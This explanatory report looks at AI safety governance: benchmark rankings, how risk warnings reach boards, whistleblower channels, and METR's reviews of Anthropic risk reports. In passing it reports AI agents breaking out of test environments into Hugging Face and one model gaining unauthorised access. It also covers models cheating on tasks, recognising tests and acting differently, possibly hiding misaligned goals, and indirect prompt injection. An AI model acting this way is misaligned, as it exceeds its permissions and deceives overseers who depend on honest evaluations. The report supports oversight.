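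| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results largely meet five of the six conditions for comparability, since every model faces the same threat, tests and scale, Gray Swan keeps the same material secret for all of them, and each result belongs to a named model. Only the dates vary. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. Smaller differences are less certain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so with other scenarios it might have finished near GPT-6.2 Sol or near Gemini 4 Neon.

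The table ranks models, and ranking companies would also require knowing how much each model is used. Google has models at 8.0% and at 62.8%. If nine-tenths of its customers' tasks went to the first and the rest to the second, the average would be about 13%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 57%. Gray Swan tests released models, so an internal model wouldn't count, even if the company used it heavily.

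The ranking also depends on the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on a test of this hazard, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A bank whose agents read customers' emails might care more about this result than about the results on cheating.

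Percentages can mislead readers who lose track of what they count. InternetUA reports a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeds. Faisal describes the same figure as successful attacks "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean that about 14 of the 15 succeeded. But a model could fit InternetUA's description even if only 17% of attacks on it succeeded, because the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attacks would be about 94% (1 − 0.83¹⁵).

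Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and says it keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

More fundamentally, such tests may not predict how models behave in real work. When METR assessed the motives of AI agents inside the four companies, it gave little weight to benchmarks of how readily models misbehave and relied more on actual incidents. Incidents are more realistic, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks.

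### When developers aim at the score

Comparison is useful mainly because it gives companies a reason to improve. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will inspire a "race to the top" in safety. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Comparison also spreads good ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study their rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help. But Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these documents rarely contain enough detail.

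Companies may raise their scores without improving safety. A framework score is especially easy to raise because a company can do it by editing a document. For example, it could add a paragraph about a risk officer but give the job to someone with no power to stop a release.

California's law makes this kind of gaming somewhat more expensive, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. On its own, the law encourages companies to promise less, while public scores encourage them to promise more. The two may work better together, although Stelling and colleagues warn that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

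Test scores are harder to improve, but developers can train directly for them. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data and models can't memorise them, but a developer could still write hundreds of similar scenarios and train on those. This might teach the model not to cheat anywhere, which is the goal, but if the model only learns to recognise this sort of test, its rank will improve without making its users any safer. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

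Gray Swan could check for this by holding back a second set of scenarios, very different from the first, and using each scenario only once. Suppose that a developer's cheating rate falls from 20% to 2% on the familiar scenarios but only from 20% to 15% on the new ones. The rate fell 18 points on the first set and 5 on the second, so just over a quarter of the improvement carried over. Publishing both figures would reward developers for improvements that carry over to new scenarios.

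Rankings can also distract people from the level of risk. The highest-scoring framework got only 34%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is the lowest cheating rate in the table, but at a million similar tasks a day, that rate would still mean 8,000 cases of cheating a day. Comparison may also lower standards. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined measure risk relative to competitors, so each company could relax its safeguards a little because the others had done so. The ranking would stay the same while the risk to everyone increased.

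Comparing companies is therefore easier to justify when many separate results are public than when they are combined into a single ranking. A company can train for one number fairly easily, but it would struggle to fake good results on cheating, prompt injection and weapons safeguards while also showing outsiders its records of real incidents. Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, because companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove. A regulator could start more modestly by requiring every frontier developer to publish, on the same date and for the same few threats, what each test found and which results it is leaving out.

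## How does news of a risk reach the people who decide?

Anthropic's own specialists draft its Risk Report. The company's policy then calls for other staff to criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report along with these criticisms. If they approve it, they must send the report, the criticisms and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

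The criticisms may be the most useful part of that bundle. An approved report is an argument its writers have had time to polish, but a director can learn from the criticisms where colleagues who know the models thought it was weak. The policy requires only that the board and the trust get all this "promptly".

Someone also has to judge whether marginal risk plays a big enough role in a report that the board and the trust must approve it themselves. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer is also one of the two people whose approval is normally enough, and so may decide whether a report needs approval beyond their own. The trust can partly check this, because in April 2026 Anthropic gave it regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a report.

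Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, assigns approval to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. It lists several, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them makes the final decision.

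The EU's code of practice divides responsibility more strictly, requiring companies that sign it to assign four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving independent assurance that the system works. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the business activities that create the risk. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive who wants to release a model also has the final say on its risk assessment, unless the board steps in.

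The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and suggests checkable signs of one. For example, staff might say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, or the company might show that people use its internal reporting channels and that managers act on what they learn.

These routes mostly carry what somebody has already put in a report, but OpenAI's top executives received a warning directly by email. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees wrote to them that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The warning reached people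 with the power to act on it, but went no further because they also had a release date to meet. A board committee that relied on the same executives for its information would probably not have learned of it.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes later warnings as well. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed some signs that its models were escaping from their test environments and failed to act on others. Better monitoring helps with the signs nobody noticed. In October, OpenAI said that in a replay of events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But an early warning is only useful if whoever receives it is willing to stop a test.

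### Why bad news softens on the way up

People dislike delivering bad news even when it isn't their fault. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, students learned that a participant who had not yet arrived should phone home about some news. Some students heard that the news was good and others that it was bad. When the participant arrived, students were more likely to pass on the full message if the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the "mum effect".

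The students had not caused the bad news and had no career at stake. An engineer who reports that a safeguard has failed may have built the safeguard, and may be speaking to the person who decides on promotions. You would expect the effect to be stronger for the engineer.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% of them remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Fear of punishment was less common than either that or the feeling that speaking up would be pointless. The study was small and relied on people's memories, so it can't show how common silence is at an AI company. But it suggests that a rule against retaliation will fix only part of the problem,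 because it doesn't help people who expect their boss to ignore them or their colleagues to resent them.

Fear can stop news of a flaw from reaching the people who decide, even when several people know about it. Suppose that five people know about a flaw, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If fear lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of a report falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). In a real team, the chance would probably be even lower, because people who see their colleagues keeping quiet tend to keep quiet too.

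News that gets passed on can still lose detail. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier had people pass information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along chains of ten. As the messages travelled, they became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain. People also reshaped the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's view of the danger. A manager who already thinks a model is safe may reshape a report in the same way without meaning to deceive.

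Caveats are especially easy to drop because the summary reads better without them. If a risk report has ten important caveats and each summariser keeps any given caveat 70% of the time, an average of about 3.4 will be left (10 × 0.7³) after the team leader, the department head and the chief executive's office have each summarised it. The board then misses about two-thirds of the warnings, even though nobody in the chain has done anything outrageous.

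AI summaries don't necessarily solve this. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared almost 5,000 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Newer models may well be better, but a company that uses one to brief its directors should check that the summaries keep the caveats.

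### What the top officials heard about Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to keep hot gas in. They wanted NASA to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest launch so far. They expected the rings to be about 20°F colder than that in the morning.

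Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were in charge of the boosters, objected that the evidence was inconclusive because gas had also leaked past a seal on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and when the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

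| Who was speaking | What they passed on |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Don't launch below 53°F |
| Thiokol's managers, after the break | The data are inconclusive, so launch |
| Marshall's managers, to the officials in charge of the launch | Nothing about the objection |

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the joint's recent problems, that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

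The engineers had better evidence than they managed to show. The debate that night concentrated on flights where the O-rings had suffered damage, and on those flights alone the temperatures formed no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

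If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. A manager could have disputed that figure, but it would have been much harder to dismiss than a general worry about the cold. It also fits in one sentence, so it might have reached the top managers intact.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers at Marshall followed NASA's rules and did not hide the truth. In her account, the shuttle had flown several times with damaged O-rings and come back safely, so engineers and managers had gradually come to accept some damage as normal. Marshall's managers believed they had settled the matter at their own level, as the rules allowed. If Vaughan is right, honest managers are not enough, and the rules also have to send some disagreements upward even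 when the people below think they have resolved them.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that NASA's engineers and managers also disagreed about the risk of shuttle flights in general. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

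Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22% by the engineers' estimate (1 − 0.99²⁵) and 0.025% by management's. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and two were lost with their crews, or about 1 flight in 68, so the engineers' estimate was if anything a little optimistic.

A gap this large can arise without anyone lying. If an estimate passes through three levels of management and each one makes it ten times smaller, 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 100,000. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 and the third was 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000 when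 Feynman pressed him.

In an afternoon, an AI company's board could ask the people who test a model and the executives who approve its release to separately estimate the chance of a specified kind of serious incident in the next year. If the testers wrote 5% and the executives wrote 0.1%, the directors could start by asking why the estimates differ.

### Columbia and the briefing slide

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers at Boeing analysed whether the damage was dangerous and presented the results to NASA on slides. One slide had the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds reassuring. Near the bottom, in smaller type, it listed the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the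 tests.

Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the slide in its report, with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information. The board said it was easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. It found that as information moved up from analysts to middle managers and then to leaders, explanations and supporting evidence dropped out. The board cited NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers as an example of its poor technical communication.

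On the slides, the headline gave the conclusion and a minor bullet point gave the reason not to believe it. Even a well-written summary can make the same mistake. A risk report could call the chance of sabotage "very low" on the first page and explain only on page 80 that the tests relied on the assumption that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A report can avoid this by stating its most important assumption in the same sentence as the verdict.

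Staff also knew things that never appeared on a slide. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not follow through on any of the attempts. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it to the managers he was criticising. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

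### A standard for reporting upward

During the 2008 financial crisis, many banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or market failed, because the information was spread across separate computer systems. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, responded in January 2013 with *Principles for Effective Risk Data Aggregation and Risk Reporting*.

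Eleven of the 14 principles are for the banks themselves. Some concern data. A bank should be able to gather accurate and complete figures on all its important risks, fast enough to be useful in a crisis. Others concern the reports, which should be accurate, cover every major risk, make sense to the reader, come often enough and go to the right people. The board has to decide what information it needs, and should know about any gaps in what it gets. The bank should also check with readers from time to time that its reports are still useful.

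Completeness is the most valuable idea here for AI. A bank reconciles its figures by comparing totals from different systems and investigating when they don't match. Anthropic's weapons screening missed contractors' conversations for almost a year, and a reconciliation could have caught that within weeks. If one system records a billion conversations in a month and the filter records only 990 million, anyone comparing the totals can see that 10 million conversations bypassed the filter, even without knowing why.

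Banks have found it hard to comply. The largest were supposed to follow the principles by January 2016, but in a November 2023 progress report, the committee judged that only 2 of 31 fully complied with every principle. No principle had been fully adopted by all 31. A large part of the reason was old, fragmented computer systems, which are expensive to replace.

That is a discouraging record for a standard backed by regulators. AI developers have some advantages over banks, since they are younger, have newer systems and can keep detailed logs of what their models do. But a bank's loan has a value in dollars, whereas two engineers may reasonably disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour was an attempt at deception. An AI version of the Basel principles would probably work best for plain facts, such as how much activity the monitors cover, how many alarms they raise and how long staff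 take to look at them. It could do much less for judgements about what those facts mean.

### Ways around the hierarchy

When a manager doesn't want to hear about a problem, it helps if staff can tell someone else. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose the recipient, and at least one option is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. For complaints about that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

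Anthropic must investigate each report promptly and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unfounded ones. Including the unfounded ones is a good requirement, because otherwise the managers who dismissed a complaint would also control whether directors learned of it. If a report is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

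The channel covers breaches of the policy, but a danger can exist without a breach. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring might have struggled to name a rule that anyone had broken. Anthropic has made such concerns somewhat easier to raise by letting staff ask informally whether something might be a violation, a change it announced in March 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk a way to report serious dangers anonymously. Developers must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against these employees for taking such concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The EU code protects workers who give the authorities information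 about systemic risks.

Neither rule clearly covers a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. This gap matters because an evaluator may understand a technical warning much better than a prosecutor would.

Anonymity has limits too. If only four people knew about a failed test, their manager can guess who reported it. Wide access helps with this and is one of the better features of Anthropic's approach. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. When 200 people can compare the report with what they have seen at work, many of them might object to a misleading sentence, and it is harder to identify which one complained. Marshall's managers might have found it harder to leave out Thiokol's objection if the engineers had been able to read what the launch officials received that night.

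### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

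OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not disclose what the violations were, or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

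The researchers tell it differently. In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their accounts of the individual cases vary:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
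| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | He put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

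Wang says she once opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a leak to *The Information*, a technology news site, about a design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dispute, asking for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.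 The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also complained that when OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, it left out the employees' warnings about monitoring.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The disappearing messages could reflect an attempt to hide a leak or an ordinary wish for privacy. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details of a personnel case private, but outsiders then have to take its word on the one point that matters. Both accounts could also be partly true, since employees can break a confidentiality rule while doing work they sincerely think the company wants, especially if the rule is new or unclear.

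The effect on the remaining staff depends much less on who is right. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs suddenly, and that OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what they did wrong. An employee who is unsure what is allowed will probably avoid some conversations that are allowed, including some the company needs. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening. They are not neutral, but the research on silence gives some reason to believe them.

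OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three cases. The researchers asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and a page of plain rules would help a lot. The page could list what staff may tell an evaluator without asking, what needs approval and from whom, and which messaging apps are allowed. Staff who knew the rules could speak freely within them, and fewer would be frightened the next time a colleague was dismissed for breaking one.

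The company's board could also use the anonymous surveys that the EU code suggests to find out whether staff have become more afraid to speak up. If 80% of safety staff said in the spring that they were comfortable raising concerns and only 55% said so in the winter, the directors would have a problem even if they thought the dismissals were justified. A count of internal complaints would be a much worse guide, since it might fall either because the company had become safer or because staff were afraid to complain.

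## Who checks a report, and what do the checks find?

METR has reviewed all or part of four Anthropic risk reports since October 2025. It agreed that the risk was low or very low in the pilot report, in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in the chapters on automated research in both company-wide reports. But METR also found mistakes, and it thought one chapter's evidence was too weak to establish its conclusion.

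Anthropic's own staff check the reports first. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report, and METR saw drafts of both reviews. The August report contains a review by Claude. As thezvi notes, Claude raised the worry that Anthropic's alignment tests lose value because the company knows in advance what it will measure. Claude is also the subject of the report, so its criticisms, which a reader can check against the evidence, deserve more weight than its praise.

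### What a reviewer has to judge

Anthropic's policy requires an external reviewer to judge whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning is strong. The reviewer must also explain any disagreement with the key claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

Reviewers see the full text, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, so they can also judge the redactions. They comment on how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons are convincing, and whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. They also have to disclose whether any of the redacted text matters to their disagreements with the report, because outsiders have no other way to know.

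External review is compulsory only if two conditions are met. Anthropic must have concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research, and the public version must be so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive. Anthropic has not yet concluded that any model crosses the threshold, and its decision in July that steady AI progress would not count as crossing it made compulsory review less likely.

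In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a public or private review, regardless of the company's conclusions. It had not requested one when the August report came out, according to thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and since April it has also needed the trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers would not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have a relative, partner or housemate there. In July Anthropic clarified that it may split a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each part.

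Reviewers should receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. For now, a review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one.

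### The survey of 16 employees

In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based the rating mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

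METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing a junior researcher had to give the same answer as one who thought the chance was 45%. Even if every employee had chosen that answer, the result would have shown only that they all put the chance below 50%. Anthropic's main stated reason for calling the risk of catastrophe very low was that the model could not do this job, although being able to do it would not make catastrophe certain.

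The result was not unanimous at first, either:

| Answer | At first | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Never answered directly | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic messaged the five people who had given higher answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The February report counted all 16 as believing that the model fell short, which METR called a miscount because one of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%.

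Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose eight people misread a question, and four answer too high and four too low. If the company contacts only those who answered too high, it corrects their mistakes and leaves the others. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

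The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next level of risk, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because of its own experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity.

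The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but research could speed up enormously without full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, human researchers might only have to choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's executives approved the report before those months of public use, so they had weaker evidence than METR.

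METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1%" to the survey or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and other measures of progress, such as how efficient AI algorithms were becoming and how much Anthropic was spending on research.

METR wrote two versions of its review. One covers the February report as it stood on 27 April, and the other assumes that Anthropic will correct the sentence about the survey. The second version drops the complaint about the miscount but keeps the main objections to the survey. A company can easily correct a sentence, but a better survey takes more work and might produce a less welcome answer.

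### Terms and timing

METR started this review on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published both versions on 8 May. The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither.

The terms for METR's five reviews have varied:

| Subject | Published | Days after the report | Anthropic's power over the review | Effect |
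|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | 28 October 2025 | 0 | Check for confidential information | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 12 March 2026 | 30 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research, February | 8 May 2026 | 73 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, August | 20 October 2026 | 67 | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor rewording |
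| Automated research, August | 5 November 2026 | 83 | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes any important redactions |

The veto was probably less dangerous than it sounds. Anthropic let METR say publicly during the review that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. A reviewer might still soften a sentence to avoid a veto, and readers would have no way to tell.

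The delays are a more practical problem. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers on 7 April, a month before METR's review of the February chapter came out. The review did not cover that model, so a minister who read it in May as reassurance about Anthropic's best system would have been mistaken.

### What METR found on sabotage

The pilot is the best example of an outside question changing a report. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it considered important, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look good. According to an appendix in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,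 and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had spoken to only one by the time of publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR still thought it possible, though unlikely, that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing anything suspicious.

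Four months later, METR had stronger objections to the report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but finds two major weaknesses in the argument for that conclusion. The first was that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR had also seen it cheat in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though the checks differed. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on the same survey of 16 people.

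METR graded each of the report's four main claims. It agreed or mostly agreed with three, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. Most of Anthropic's argument depends on that claim, so anyone who read only the summary and the final verdict would have missed the most important disagreement.

METR said it was more confident in the verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody yet knew that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real system during testing in January. A lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. METR addressed a related weakness by recommending that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of coding sessions instead of 10%. If that 10% is chosen at random,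 a harmful act confined to one session has a 90% chance of going unmonitored.

The report had five redactions, and METR thought all five protected legitimate interests. It suggested a more accurate label for one and thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in another redaction with little downside. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its updated review.

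### What METR found in the August report

METR has reviewed two chapters of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal text of the misalignment chapter to work from. They made small changes to their draft after Anthropic commented on it, but did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access to internal data for the chapter on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than one over survey wording, because thresholds are supposed to determine when a company does more. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to change its finding, or even to reply, when a reviewer disagrees.

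### How independent are the reviewers?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but objects that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It concludes that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The commentary predates the trust's power to request reviews, which answers part of the objection only if the trust uses it.

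Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends.

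Defenders of the arrangement can point out that METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, exposed a miscount, and kept its original criticism public after the company agreed to a correction. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have done this. Still, METR has agreed with most of the company's overall verdicts. A good reviewer would do so if the risk was low, but a timid one would do so whatever the risk. The arrangement will face a harder test when a reviewer thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

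Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. METR has shown it will disagree in public, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Its need to stay on good terms with companies had also already affected some of its decisions in the industry report.

According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave a six-member METR team employee-like access in October, with company hardware and office space, and cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

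Reviewers with greater access also see more that they can't publish. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment of research at the company had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. It helps that METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of ambiguous material they can't see, so its independence matters even more.

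### What audit powers would change

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But unlike an AI company with its evaluators, a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. An AI auditor with similar legal powers could demand records, choose which employees to interview, and stay after an unwelcome finding.

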